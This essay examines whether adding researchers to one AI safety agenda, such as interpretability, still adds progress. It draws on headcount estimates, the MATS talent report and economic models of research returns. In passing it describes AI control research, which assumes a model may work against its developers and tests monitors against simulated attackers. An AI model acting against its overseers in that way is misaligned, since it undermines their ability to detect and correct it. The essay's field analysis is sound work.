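# When Adding Researchers to One AI Safety Agenda Stops Adding Progress

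## The question and how it arose

If an AI safety team has 100 people working on one research agenda and enough money to hire one more, the team lead must judge whether the new person would advance that agenda at all, and whether they would contribute more elsewhere. Funders face the same choice when they receive another proposal on a topic they already support, as do researchers deciding what to work on next.

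AI safety researchers try to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Much of their work is motivated by the worry that a capable system could pursue goals its developers never intended, and that the developers might fail to notice or be unable to stop it. Technical researchers study the systems through experiments and theory, while governance researchers work on the laws and institutions around AI.

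Technical researchers divide their work into agendas, or research directions. Each agenda is a set of questions that people pursue with shared methods and a shared account of how the answers would make AI safer. In mechanistic interpretability, for example, researchers look inside a trained neural network for the structures that produce its behaviour. They hope this will let developers check a model for dangerous reasoning directly instead of trusting its answers. In AI control, researchers assume that a model may be working against its developers, so they build monitors and restrictions around it and test these by having people or other models play the attacker. Someone who can do one of these jobs can often learn the other, so a person hired for interpretability may well be someone who would otherwise have worked on control.

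Progress on an agenda means getting closer to the safety benefit its researchers hope for. Papers are a rough measure of that progress, and sometimes a poor one.

### Average and marginal returns

The average return is an agenda's total progress divided by the number of people on it. The marginal return is the extra progress that one more person brings. A hiring decision turns on the marginal return, because the people already there will do their work either way. (If the newcomer slows them down, that loss counts against the newcomer.) The two can come far apart, as in this invented example, with progress in arbitrary units per year:

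| Researchers | Total progress | Average return | Marginal return of the last to join |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 | 9 | 8 |
| 3 | 24 | 8 | 6 |
| 4 | 28 | 7 | 4 |
| 5 | 28 | 5.6 | 0 |
| 6 | 27 | 4.5 | −1 |

Returns diminish up to the fourth researcher, with each newcomer adding less progress than the one before but still adding some. The fifth adds none, so the return is zero. The sixth brings a negative return, as total progress falls from 28 to 27, perhaps because colleagues spend more time correcting the newcomer's work than the work is worth. Average progress per researcher is still 4.5, so a funder who looked only at that average would see six fairly productive people and might well pay for a seventh.

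Diminishing returns are easy to confuse with negative returns, and confusing them leads to bad decisions. Suppose the next researcher would add 5 units on a second agenda. The third researcher should still join the first agenda, where they would add 6. The fourth should join the second, even though they would add 4 units to the first and the first averages 7 units per researcher. An agenda can therefore be useful to work on and still be the wrong choice for the next researcher. It can also be a mistake to avoid an agenda because its returns are falling. If every other opening were worth only 3 units, the fourth researcher should join the first agenda.

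This arithmetic works only if progress on two agendas can be measured in the same unit. In practice, someone has to judge how much progress on each would reduce the danger from AI, and people in the field disagree a good deal about that.

### MATS and its three types of worker

Much of the argument over how many researchers AI safety needs concerns whom to train. The ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program (MATS) pairs people entering technical AI safety with established researchers, who mentor them through a ten-week research phase. Because the skills usually take years to build, MATS relies heavily on selection and prefers applicants who already have most of them. To decide which kinds of people to select, its staff need some view of what the field lacks.

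In May 2024, *Talent Needs of Technical AI Safety Teams*, by yams (a username), Jones and colleagues, drew on interviews with leading people in the field to describe the workers these teams need. It sorted them into three types.

Iterators are strong experimenters who run one experiment, learn from it and move quickly to the next, usually on an agenda that someone else set up. The central example yams and colleagues give is Ethan Perez, who is known for contributing to many empirical projects.

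Connectors, such as Paul Christiano, link experiments to theory, and new agendas tend to come from them. By this account, most small safety organisations grew around the ideas of one connector, who then wanted a team to pursue them. Connectors take a long time to develop, and inexperienced ones tend to contribute little.

Amplifiers know enough to be useful as researchers but do their best work as managers and communicators. Their effect comes through other people's output.

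The types are loose, and experienced researchers often fit more than one. They still matter for marginal returns because each contributes something different. An iterator works through a list of experiments, a good connector makes the list longer or better, and an amplifier increases the number of people who can work on it at once. After a hundred people have worked through the best experiments, another iterator has to choose from what is left, while a connector might find a new place to start. Most of the organisations interviewed wanted iterators.

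Later researchers might add less to an agenda because they are less able, for example if a training programme has to lower its bar to expand. yams, in another forum discussion, doubted that this happens much at MATS, because mentors choose scholars by their own criteria and seldom compete for the same ones, and because the sixth cohort was both the largest so far and, according to mentors' feedback, the most skilled. That feedback covers only one cohort and comes from the people who selected it. But even if yams is right, the argument for diminishing returns still holds, because a crowded agenda would limit what the hundred-and-first researcher could add, even if that researcher were as able as the first.

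### The exchange under the report

MATS posted the report on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people trying to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. One commenter argued that talent need, meaning what organisations say they want to hire, is a limited measure of impact. The commenter expected marginal returns to fall as more people join the same research direction. If 100 people were already doing interpretability research, they would be doing most of the easiest useful work, and the problem would be worse if the newcomers were iterators. But the commenter thought adding people might still be worthwhile if timelines are short, meaning that AI that can do most research is at most a few years away, because producing usable results quickly could then be among the most important things to do.

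The figure of 100 was hypothetical, and the commenter gave no evidence that the easy problems run out there rather than at 30 or 3,000. The objection is still central to the question, because an organisation can truthfully report that it wants more iterators even when each one adds less than the last.

yams replied at length, and called the objection a good point. The first part of the reply came from the interviews. Many interviewees had asked for something on the scale of "50 more iterators", with 10 amplifiers as their managers and one or two connectors besides. They were working on different agendas, so yams inferred that each agenda could probably take on more than 100 iterators if it were not for a shortage of managers and, to a lesser extent, of money. Iterators with enough experience to design their own follow-up experiments would make the room larger still.

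From this, yams concluded that the field had plenty of easy problems left and a huge backlog of experiments, so the commenter's figure of 100 should be raised by "a few" orders of magnitude. Because the field was growing slowly compared with its needs, yams thought demand for iterators would probably hold even if timelines were long. The provisional advice was to prioritize iterators and amplifiers for at least a few months and then reassess.

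The state of the science was another reason for optimism. yams recalled a remark, attributed to the physicist Paul Dirac, about a period when "second-rate physicists could do first-rate work." yams thought AI safety looked similar because it was growing rapidly, many people had already made real contributions, and its competing ideas were still unsettled. Such a field has a lot of routine work worth doing.

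Then yams conceded that adding more of the same kind of talent brings diminishing returns, but argued that members of mixed teams multiply one another's work. On this view, five iterators, one amplifier and one connector working together on mechanistic interpretability would achieve more than 30 iterators. The report's advice was meant to fill gaps in the existing pool of researchers, and yams considered job openings and grant-makers' preferences a decent guide to those gaps.

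The two agreed that returns fall but disagreed about how soon. If "a few" orders of magnitude means two or three, yams expected the easy problems to run low at somewhere between 10,000 and 100,000 people, while the commenter expected it at 100. The interviews don't support a number as high as yams's. A research lead who wants 50 more iterators has given some reason to think there is work for 50, and perhaps, at a stretch, for 100, but nobody in the quoted example was asking for thousands. Having work for 100 people also doesn't establish the marginal return, since the hundredth experiment on the list may be worth far less than the first.

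The condition about managers deserves more attention than the headline figure. Adam Jermyn, on the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic, objected in the same thread that the big AI companies do not all need iterators most. His team considered managers its most important hire and expected management capacity to limit its growth. yams replied that the two accounts were compatible, because one manager makes room for five to ten more iterators. If the team could not otherwise have hired those people, the manager is in a sense responsible for about half of their output, making the manager "worth" 2.5 to 5 employees.

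On those numbers, the marginal return depends at least as much on the next person's role as on how many people are already there. A team of 100 whose managers have no spare capacity might gain little from another iterator but a lot from another manager. The interviewees wanted 50 iterators and 10 amplifiers, a five-to-one ratio that fits the lower end of yams's range. The higher figure for the whole agenda looks harder to reach, because 10,000 iterators would need 1,000 to 2,000 managers, and yams and colleagues found managers in short supply in the field.

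The claim that seven people would achieve more than thirty is also a strong one. It requires the small team to achieve more than four times as much per person, and good management alone may not be enough for that. If the connector added nothing, the team's output would come from its five well-managed iterators, and each of the thirty would have to achieve less than a sixth of what one of those iterators does. Otherwise, the connector must make a very large difference by choosing better experiments. Both are conceivable, and thirty people with no manager could certainly waste a great deal of effort. But yams gave no data for the comparison, so it is best read as an experienced person's opinion about which team would achieve more, with the numbers as illustration.

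Neither side said much about the second half of the team lead's problem, whether the new person would do more elsewhere. Another commenter came close, pointing out that the interviewers had asked existing organisations what they needed. Such an organisation may want few connectors, much as a company wants only one chief executive, so its answer would hardly reflect the people who might start a new agenda. A co-author of the report replied that they had deliberately said little about founding new organisations, because that depends on the wider strategy for AI safety.

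### Which claims evidence could settle

Several of the claims in the thread are empirical, which means that somebody could in principle find out whether they are true.

| Claim | Who made it | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| With 100 people on an agenda, most of the easy problems are going or gone | The commenter | Progress per researcher as the agenda grew, and whether later results were smaller or cost more effort |
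| An agenda could take on more than 100 iterators if it had the managers and the money | yams | Whether output per person held up in teams that got both and then expanded |
| Returns stay high until an agenda has thousands of people or more | yams | The record of larger and older sciences |
| Seven people of mixed types achieve more than 30 iterators | yams | The output of teams with different mixes of people, after allowing for ability and funding |

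None of these tests is easy. Good researchers are drawn to promising agendas, so a growing agenda may keep producing good work because of who joined it, even while crowding reduces what each of them can add. It also takes time to judge a result's value, because one that looks minor in its first year may turn out to be the one that later work depends on.

The claim about short timelines is only partly empirical. Forecasters can estimate when AI will be able to do most research, and events will eventually prove them right or wrong. But how much more a usable result is worth this year than in ten years depends on what people expect to happen in between and which agenda they believe in, so two people with the same forecast could reasonably disagree about the hire.

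Anyone running the tests would first need to know how many people were working on the agenda. The commenter had assumed a number, and yams had multiplied it.

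## Counting the people already on an agenda

Headcounts in AI safety are estimates based on staff pages, publications and a good deal of guesswork. The usual unit is the full-time equivalent (FTE). Someone who works on an agenda full-time counts as 1, and someone who works on it two days a week counts as 0.4. Counting names instead would give a student who once wrote a paper on interpretability the same weight as an engineer who works on it full-time.

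Counting the people on an agenda starts with deciding which work belongs to it, and that decision can change the total more than all the other steps combined. The next step is to list the organisations that do this work and estimate how much of their staff's time goes into it. Academics and trainees need to be added separately, because lists of organisations tend to miss them. The total is best given as a range.

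### Which work belongs

In June 2026, two people who work in AI safety posted *PSA*, a short notice on the forum LessWrong whose title said that almost nobody was working on alignment. They meant the alignment of superintelligent AI, which is making sure that systems far more capable than people share human values or follow human instructions. They could name only a few groups that worked on this directly: the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which pursues a research bet by Paul Christiano; parts of Google DeepMind; probably a newly announced organisation called Sequent; and scattered people at universities or working independently. They left out control, capability evaluations, risk assessment and policy because they saw these as indirect.

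Christiano replied that "a few hundred people" were doing direct alignment work. His count included research on supervising AI systems at tasks that people struggle to check, how training generalises, mechanistic interpretability and testing models for bad behaviour. He argued that many of these techniques will probably still matter as AI becomes more powerful.

The groups in the notice probably total a few dozen people, so one answer may be ten times the other. The two sides disagreed mostly about whether work on today's models helps with superintelligence, and hardly at all about what anyone was working on. One commenter saw no reason to count ARC's speculative form of interpretability while excluding everyone who builds on existing methods. Another suggested that the narrow list could be justified because lessons from current models may not carry over, and because teams that want to fix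 current models will favour methods that work only while the model is weak. The two people who had posted the notice later narrowed its title to direct work on superintelligence, called the original title "unnecessarily provocative" and said they had no strong opinion on exactly where to draw the line.

For a hiring decision, the headcount should include people who might run the newcomer's experiments or solve the newcomer's problems first, since that would make the newcomer's work less valuable. ARC's theorists and a team testing monitors for AI control may both be working on alignment in Christiano's sense, but neither group is likely to solve the other's problems, so a headcount meant to judge crowding should keep them separate. A funder who wants to know whether the whole field is neglecting superintelligence needs to count more broadly, and has to take a side in the dispute.

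People who map the field professionally don't have a strict rule for what counts as an agenda either. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* sorts a year of published work into dozens of agendas. Its *Methodology* page says the review groups work by similar methods, similar aims or "something sociological about leaders and collaborators." Some agendas are tight programmes with a clear leader, while others, such as the routine work of making current models behave better, are enormous and have no leader. The review also splits and merges agendas from year to year, so an agenda can appear to grow or shrink when nobody has joined or left.

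### Counting by organisation

In the most detailed count, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, McAleese (2025) estimated that about 600 FTEs were working on technical AI safety in September 2025, and another 500 on non-technical work such as policy and advocacy. McAleese listed about 70 technical organisations, looked at each one's team page, LinkedIn profiles and research outputs, and then entered "an intuitive guess" for its number of FTEs.

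The post contains three different totals for technical FTEs. The rows of the table sum to 629. Removing three groups that had closed by 2025, with 25 FTEs between them, leaves 604, the figure to use for people still at work. The 645 printed at the foot of the table is left over from an earlier version, in which McAleese mistakenly entered one organisation twice.

Ten organisations are labelled "interpretability", and their rows add up to 122 FTEs. Anthropic has 40 of these, the start-up Goodfire 29, the research lab Transluce 15 and David Bau's university group 12. Six smaller groups have the remaining 26.

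The count of 122 for interpretability is less reliable than it looks because McAleese gave each organisation a single category. All 40 of Anthropic's FTEs went under interpretability, although Arb Research lists 13 safety-related teams at the company, including teams for control, alignment evaluations and model welfare. Google DeepMind's 30 all went under miscellaneous research, which leaves out its mechanistic interpretability team, even though McAleese named that team as an example of who should be counted. The first error raises the count and the second lowers it, but nobody has shown that they cancel out. The count for control is distorted more, because only Redwood Research, with 10 FTEs, and Luthien, with 1, have that label, while control researchers at Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute are in other categories.

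The total is probably too low as well. One commenter noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen since the 2022 count, as if each new count found people who had been working in the field all along. From this, the commenter inferred that the true number might be 50 to 100% higher, or roughly 900 to 1,200 technical FTEs. The inference is weaker than it seems, because McAleese had not only added organisations but also changed how the model estimates past years. The 2022 model had each organisation start with one person and grow steadily. The 2025 model gives each organisation its present staff from the day it was founded, which raises the estimates for earlier years even if no one had been overlooked.

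Better evidence for an undercount comes from people who know particular groups. One commenter thought Google DeepMind's safety team had more than 40 people, while the table lists 30. A member of the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a research group at Berkeley, put its technical staff at about 18 FTEs, while the table lists 10. The same person pointed out that McAleese had counted employees of AI safety organisations, which leaves out researchers who do similar work without calling it AI safety, and that several Chinese groups were missing. Most of the specific complaints about the technical figures were that they were too low, though people may be quicker to complain when their own group looks too small.

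McAleese's growth rate of 21% a year has a related problem. The model gives Google DeepMind 30 safety researchers in 2010, which overstates past headcount and understates growth since then. Growing from McAleese's 2022 estimate of 300 technical FTEs to 600 in 2025 would take about 26% a year, though some of that increase comes from a more thorough search.

### Counting by agenda

Arb Research avoided the single-category problem by estimating FTEs for each agenda directly. Its estimates for interpretability include:

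| Agenda | What researchers do | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Break a model into working parts and describe what each computes | 100–200 |
| Sparse coding | Split a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret | 50–100 |
| Model diffing | Compare a model before and after further training | 10–30 |

The ranges are wide because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, used only public information and did not claim to be specialists in most of the topics. They estimated 5 to 50 FTEs for control and ">500 in some sense" for the routine improvement of current models.

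The review's 14 interpretability rows overlap, so adding them up counts some people more than once. The sum is between 384 and 934 FTEs, and the upper figure is larger than McAleese's total for all of technical AI safety. The compilers say that people and work can appear under more than one agenda. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability work at Google DeepMind, appears in five of the 14 rows. "Pragmatic interpretability" and "other interpretability" have the same ten example names and the same estimate of 30 to 60 FTEs. One paper, on using a sparse coding method to see what chat training changes in a model, appears under both sparse coding and model diffing because it belongs to both.

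Overlap wouldn't distort the total if each person's time were divided among the rows. A researcher who spends half the year on sparse coding and half on model diffing would count as 0.5 in each row and 1 in the total. Arb Research doesn't say whether it divided time this way. Until that is known, a single row can serve as a rough guide to one agenda, but adding the rows doesn't give a usable headcount for interpretability.

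Rows also go out of date. Google DeepMind's interpretability team gave sparse coding lower priority during 2025, so anyone hiring for it now should check how many of those 50 to 100 FTEs remain.

### Academics and trainees

Academics are easy to find because they publish, but hard to count in full-time equivalents. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) collected papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025 and classified their authors by keywords in the papers. It found 9,634 authors whose papers were purely about safety. Only 1,233 of them had two or more papers in the collection, so about 87% had appeared once in six years.

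As a rough assumption, suppose each of the 8,401 one-paper authors spent three months on that paper. Together they would have supplied about 2,100 person-years over six years, or about 350 FTEs. That is far below 8,401, but it is more than half of McAleese's total for the technical field, so leaving academics out would also be a mistake. Some of these authors work at organisations already on McAleese's list, and Roytburg and Miller use a broad definition of safety that includes general work on making models robust and explainable.

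Nobody appears to have published a headcount for 2026 to replace McAleese's. The newest measure, in *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), is a count of papers at ten conferences. The paper used language models to classify titles and abstracts, with a narrower definition of safety. It found 160 safety papers in 2023, 580 in 2024 and 1,282 in 2025. Interpretability made up 761 of the 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025, or about 35%.

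Paper counts are an unreliable measure of how many people work in the field. They more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, while the estimated number of people grew by only 21 or 26% a year. The conferences accepted 39% more papers overall in 2025, researchers may each have written more, and academics whom McAleese missed may have moved into the area. Conference papers can also make a single agenda look much less crowded than it is. Silva's classification put just two papers under control in six years, while Arb Research found 22 outputs on control and closely related topics in one year, many of them outside the big conferences.

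Trainees are the fastest-changing part of the count. A spring 2026 estimate put the number of people finishing AI safety research fellowships that year at 2,000 to 2,500, several times the number of technical FTEs McAleese had counted the previous September. If every fellowship lasted ten weeks, like the research phase at MATS, the fellows would supply 400 to 500 FTEs that year.

It is less clear how many of them stay. MATS reports that 80% of its alumni from before 2025 went on to work in AI safety, but MATS is unusually prestigious, and short or remote programmes may well do worse. Some fellows also go through more than one programme. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* covers about 600 alumni, of whom 13 had moved directly between MATS and SPAR, another research programme, and 16 more between MATS and two others. A count of completed fellowships would include each of these people at least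 twice.

Even so, the inflow is much larger than the measured growth. At 21% a year, 604 FTEs would grow by about 130 in a year, while at least fifteen times as many people were due to finish a fellowship. Hiring may have sped up in 2026, or many fellows may be working in places McAleese did not look. A large share have probably also not found full-time research jobs in the field, partly because experienced people can supervise only a limited number of newcomers. A team lead should therefore ask the programmes how many of their fellows are working on the same agenda, and how many of those have a position to go to, rather than add 2,000 people to the headcount.

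### A range for interpretability

For interpretability as a whole, the evidence supports a range of roughly 100 to 400 FTEs in late 2025. The lower end is McAleese's 122 minus 20, assuming that only half of Anthropic's 40 worked on interpretability. The upper end doubles 122 to 244, to allow for the largest suggested undercount, then adds about 120 FTEs for one-paper authors, assuming interpretability's share of them matches its 35% share of Silva's papers. The total of around 365 probably counts some academics twice, so 400 is generous. As a loose check, an interviewer for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours told Nanda that "hundreds of people" were contributing to mechanistic interpretability, though that counts people rather than FTEs. Growth of 21% a year would put the range at about 130 to 500 by December 2026.

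The commenter's hypothetical figure of 100 interpretability researchers was therefore realistic, and the agenda has probably passed it. But a newcomer to model diffing would join roughly 10 to 30 people, plus any sparse coding researchers who might run the same comparisons. Nobody can yet test yams's threshold, somewhere above 10,000 people, within AI safety, because even the generous estimate for the entire technical field in 2025 was about 1,200.

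## Estimating what one more researcher adds

A funder who knows that 100 people work on an agenda still needs some idea of how progress grows with headcount to estimate what one more would add. Nobody has measured that relationship for an AI safety agenda. Economists have studied the same question for whole economies for decades, because they think long-run growth depends on a supply of new ideas. Their formula is simple enough to apply to a single agenda, though their numbers transfer less well.

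### The knowledge production function

In the leading growth models of the early 1990s, an economy with more researchers would grow faster. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, argued that this did not fit the record of industrialised countries. The United States kept adding researchers during the twentieth century while its growth stayed at around 2% a year, as Almeida, Naudé and Sequeira recount in *Artificial Intelligence and the Discovery of New Ideas* (2024). Jones's answer was a more flexible formula for how research produces knowledge, which economists call the knowledge production function. In the form that Jones gives in *Growth and Ideas* (2004), with the symbols slightly simplified, it is:

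new knowledge per year = c × N^λ × A^φ

N is the number of researchers and A is the stock of knowledge they already have. The constant c sets the scale, and the exponents λ (lambda) and φ (phi) control how much N and A matter.

If λ is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the new knowledge they produce in a year. Jones expected the true value to be lower, because some of the added researchers would duplicate others' work. Economists call this "stepping on toes". A λ above 1 would mean that researchers make one another more productive.

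φ is the net result of two effects that pull in opposite directions. Earlier discoveries can make today's researchers more effective, as when someone in interpretability uses tools that predecessors built. But researchers also tend to find the most obvious ideas first. Jones compares this to fishing in a pond stocked with only 100 fish, where each catch may make the next one harder. If the first effect is stronger, φ is positive and past work makes new work easier. If the second is stronger, φ is negative.

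Almeida and colleagues treat any φ below 1 as a sign that ideas are running out, because they want to know whether knowledge can keep growing by the same percentage each year. A team lead cares about how much each researcher adds, so φ = 0 is the better threshold here.

### Crowding and depletion

Crowding pulls λ below 1, and depletion lowers φ. Both make later researchers less productive, but only crowding depends on how many people are working at the same time. A funder who can pay for ten person-years of work therefore gains from spreading them over a longer period if the problem is crowding, but not if it is depletion.

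Suppose one researcher working alone on an agenda makes 1 unit of progress a year. If the only problem is crowding, with λ = 0.5 and φ = 0, ten researchers make about 3.2 units in one year, about a third of the 10 units that one researcher would make in ten years.

In an agenda where depletion is the only problem (λ = 1 and φ = −1) and researchers start with 10 units of knowledge, the first ten person-years add about 7.3 units and the next ten add 5. These figures are the same whether ten people work for one year or one person works for ten, because the difficulty of the work depends on how many problems have already been solved. The general solution to the equation in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) confirms that when λ is 1, progress depends only on the total amount of work.

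A funder who believes an agenda is crowded can stagger the hires if there is time to wait. One who believes it is depleted needs a different agenda, or a connector who can find new problems. If half the researchers move elsewhere, crowding eases at once, but depletion remains because the easy problems are already solved.

The simplest way to estimate returns is to divide the growth rate of knowledge by the growth rate of research effort, but this doesn't separate crowding from depletion. When knowledge and effort both grow steadily, the ratio equals λ/(1 − φ). If headcount grows by 20% a year and knowledge by 10%, the ratio is 0.5. Both of the agendas above would produce that ratio, though staggering hires would help only one of them. Erdil and colleagues need at least four measurements of the stock of knowledge at different dates to separate the two exponents, and more if the data are noisy.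 Most AI safety agendas are only a few years old and have no agreed measure of knowledge.

### From the average researcher to the next one

At any given moment the stock of knowledge is fixed, so c and A^φ can go into a single number, k, which is the yearly progress that one person would make alone. Total yearly progress, R, is then:

R = k × N^λ

The extra progress from a small increase in N is the slope of this curve:

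λ × k × N^(λ − 1) = λ × R/N

R/N is the average progress per researcher, so the marginal researcher adds λ times that average. With λ = 0.5, a team of 100 makes 10k units of progress a year, or 0.1k each, and the next person adds about 0.05k. A funder who roughly knows the average therefore needs only a value for λ to estimate what one more researcher would add.

| λ | Doubling the team multiplies yearly progress by | To double progress, multiply the team by | The 11th researcher adds, compared with the 101st |
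|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15 | 32 | 6.1 times as much |
| 0.5 | 1.41 | 4 | 3.1 times as much |
| 0.75 | 1.68 | 2.5 | 1.8 times as much |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | the same |

Even at λ = 0.5, growing from ten people to a hundred cuts a newcomer's contribution to about a third of what it was. That is a real loss, but hardly a reason on its own to stop hiring. The estimate is also not very sensitive to uncertainty about headcount. Interpretability had somewhere between 100 and 400 FTEs in late 2025, and with k held fixed, the next researcher would add half as much at 400 as at 100.

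### The case for logarithmic returns

People in effective altruism often assume that returns diminish more steeply, with each doubling of total effort bringing the same amount of progress. If effort is measured by headcount, going from 100 researchers to 200 adds only as much progress as going from 10 to 20, although it takes ten times as many new people. The 11th researcher adds nearly ten times as much as the 101st.

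Cotton-Barratt (2015) argued for this curve in *The law of logarithmic returns*, part of a series on how to set research priorities. The series starts with a single problem whose difficulty nobody knows, even to within a factor of ten. If solving it will take between 1 and 1,024 person-years, and the answer is equally likely to come in any doubling within that range, then each of the ten doublings has a 10% chance of success. The first doubling takes one person-year and the last takes 512. Cotton-Barratt shows that, in general, the chance of success from one more unit of work, judged before anyone starts, is inversely proportional to the amount of work that comes before it.

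Because a research field contains many problems, Cotton-Barratt also assumed that their difficulty ranges over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more or less valuable, and that no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest. If researchers solve the easiest problems first, they will find about as many problems that take 10 to 20 person-years as problems that take 100 to 200. The two groups provide roughly the same benefit, but the second takes ten times the work.

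Researchers don't know in advance which problems are easiest, but this matters little. In one spreadsheet model, Cotton-Barratt had them work on 100 problems in parallel, each 5% harder than the last. When total effort rose from 200 units to 1,000, the marginal return fell to about a quarter, close to the fifth that logarithmic returns would give. The match got worse as the problems ran out. Between 1,000 and 2,000 units, the return fell by a factor of only 1.4, whereas logarithmic returns would have halved it. Cotton-Barratt was inclined to discount this mismatch because in most real fields more work raises more questions.

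There is less real-world evidence than theory. The philosopher Nicholas Rescher arrived at the same law in 1978 by observing that first-rate discoveries came at a steady rate while the resources going into science grew exponentially. Approvals of new drugs in the United States follow a similar pattern, although Cotton-Barratt acknowledges that a shortage of easy discoveries may not fully explain it. These are old and very large fields. Cotton-Barratt also cites Roland Wagner-Döbler, who compared the number of first-rate contributors to a field with the total number and found a logarithmic relationship in mature fields but a square-root one, matching λ = 0.5, in young fields. The number of first-rate contributors is a rough measure of progress, but since AI safety is a young field, this finding is a reason to prefer the square-root curve.

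The law also concerns all the work ever done on an agenda, while λ concerns the people working on it now. If two agendas each have 100 people, but one has 100 person-years of past work and the other has 500, then under logarithmic returns another person-year on the older agenda is worth about a fifth as much. The law therefore describes depletion, which staggering the hires would not prevent. It is reasonable to use headcount in place of total effort, as in the comparison of the 11th and 101st researchers, only for agendas that have been running for about the same length of time.

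Effective altruists assume logarithmic returns when they compare causes by importance, tractability and neglectedness. Under that assumption, if two causes are equally important and tractable and one has a tenth of the resources, an extra dollar there does ten times as much good. Some tasks don't have diminishing returns. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* describes a pile of trash in a backyard, where each load takes about as much work to haul away as the one before. Some safety work may be closer to this, such as running a standard set of tests on every new model. The post also covers problems that have no solution, where extra effort achieves nothing.

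Another objection is that a young field may have increasing returns at first. Before researchers agree on what the problems are, there may be few easy ones to solve, and the first people may spend years on false starts and basic tools. Those who join later can use the tools and skip the false starts. Some projects also need a minimum size. Raising the budget for a new pandemic vaccine from $1 million to $2 million would hardly change the chance of vaccinating the world, because distribution alone costs far more than that, but raising it from $100 billion to $200 billion might. Cotton-Barratt accepted that the law can break down at the beginning of a field, although the guess in the companion post is that early returns would be higher than the law implies, which doesn't mean they would increase.

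Nobody knows how long such a phase would last in AI safety. The possibility of one is a better argument for adding a sixth person to a group of five than for adding a 101st to interpretability, where researchers already share tools and a large literature. It is also a reason not to assume that the smallest agenda is the best one to join.

### How large λ might be

The broadest estimate of λ comes from *Stepping on toes in the production of knowledge* (Sequeira and Neves, 2020), a meta-regression that pools published estimates and checks which features of the studies go with higher or lower results. The average was about 0.2. Taken literally, doubling the number of researchers would raise the output of new knowledge by 15%, and the next researcher would add a fifth as much as the average one. Sequeira and Neves also found some evidence of publication bias, meaning that some results were more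 likely to be published than others, so the average may not represent everything economists have found.

The estimates behind the average tended to be higher when a study measured research by labour and lower when it covered only rich countries. Labour is closer to headcount than spending is, so the labour result is probably more relevant to what one more person adds, and it suggests a value above 0.2.

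There are stronger reasons not to apply 0.2 directly to an agenda of 100 people. Many of the studies Sequeira and Neves cite compare countries or regions, such as OECD members or the regions of Spain. A country that doubles its researchers can spread them over thousands of topics, where they seldom get in each other's way. A hundred people on one agenda have fewer topics to choose from, so crowding could be worse. But rival firms keep secrets and race each other for patents, while a team lead can give two people different experiments, so crowding could also be milder. It isn't clear which effect is larger.

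The measures of progress also differ. Economists usually count patents or use total factor productivity, the part of an economy's output that labour and capital do not explain. Neither is closely related to whether developers can detect a dangerous model.

Erdil and colleagues also describe how an economist may mismeasure the research input, by counting too many or too few people or by leaving out something else that drives progress, such as the computing power available for experiments. The choice of whom to count matters most in a new field, where a narrow count can grow much faster than a broad one. If the number of people using one new interpretability method grew tenfold while the number in interpretability as a whole doubled, the two counts would give very different values of λ for the same results.

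Erdil and colleagues often found that no measure of input fit the data significantly better than assuming λ = 0. The data were probably too poor to show what researchers contribute, since it would be odd if they contributed nothing. Poor data may also have lowered some of the estimates behind the 0.2.

The unit of progress can also change the shape of the curve. Suppose each doubling of effort on AI control halves the share of attacks that a monitor misses, from 8% to 4% to 2%. Returns are logarithmic if progress is counted in halvings, since each doubling of effort adds one, but they diminish faster if it is counted in extra attacks caught per hundred, since the first doubling adds 4 and the second adds 2. The funder has to decide which measure better reflects safety, because more data on the monitor won't settle that.

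Ekerdt and Wu (2024) argue in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research* that the average ability of researchers fell substantially as research expanded, and that this explains a considerable part of the long decline in research productivity. A funder considering a particular candidate can judge that person's ability directly. A discount based on the whole decline would include the effect of weaker recruits, and so undervalue a strong candidate.

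*Persistence and Uncertainty in the Academic Career* (2012) studied research on a scale closer to that of a team. It compared scientists' yearly output with the number of people they typically collaborated with. Output rose less than in proportion, with exponents of 0.51, 0.52 and 0.68 in three groups of scientists. These exponents are well above 0.2, but they are suggestive at best, because collaborators on a paper are not the same as everyone working on an agenda, and productive scientists probably attract more collaborators.

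Economists know even less about φ. Almeida and colleagues collect estimates ranging from −2.1 (Bloom and colleagues) to between 1.02 and 1.24 (Klüppel and Knott). The lowest estimate would mean that past discoveries make new ones much harder to find, while the highest would mean that they make new ones easier to find.

For an agenda of about 100 people, λ = 0.5 is a reasonable starting guess. Wagner-Döbler found the same relationship in young fields, and the value is near the bottom of the range for collaborating scientists and well above the average for economies. Anyone using it should redo the calculation with 0.2 and 0.75, and distrust a decision that only one of those values supports.

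### When the next researcher should go elsewhere

The marginal return never reaches zero on either curve. With λ = 0.5, the 10,001st researcher adds about a tenth of what the 101st did, and with logarithmic returns about a hundredth. Neither curve has a point where the easy problems suddenly run out, whether at the forum commenter's 100 people or at the 10,000 or more that yams had in mind. Both formulas leave out coordination costs, which can make returns negative in a real team. Unless those costs are large, an agenda has "stopped adding progress" only in the sense that the next researcher would add more in the best alternative use of their time.

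For a choice between two agendas, where the second is the best alternative, the next researcher should join the first if:

v₁ × λ₁ × R₁/N₁ > v₂ × λ₂ × R₂/N₂

R is yearly progress and N is headcount, as before. The new term, v, is the value of one unit of progress, or how much it reduces the danger from AI. Here is an invented example in which a unit is worth the same on both agendas:

| | Agenda 1 | Agenda 2 |
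|---|---|---|
| Headcount (N) | 100 | 10 |
| Yearly progress (R) | 200 | 15 |
| Average per researcher | 2 | 1.5 |
| Returns exponent (λ) | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| The next researcher adds about | 1 | 1.2 |

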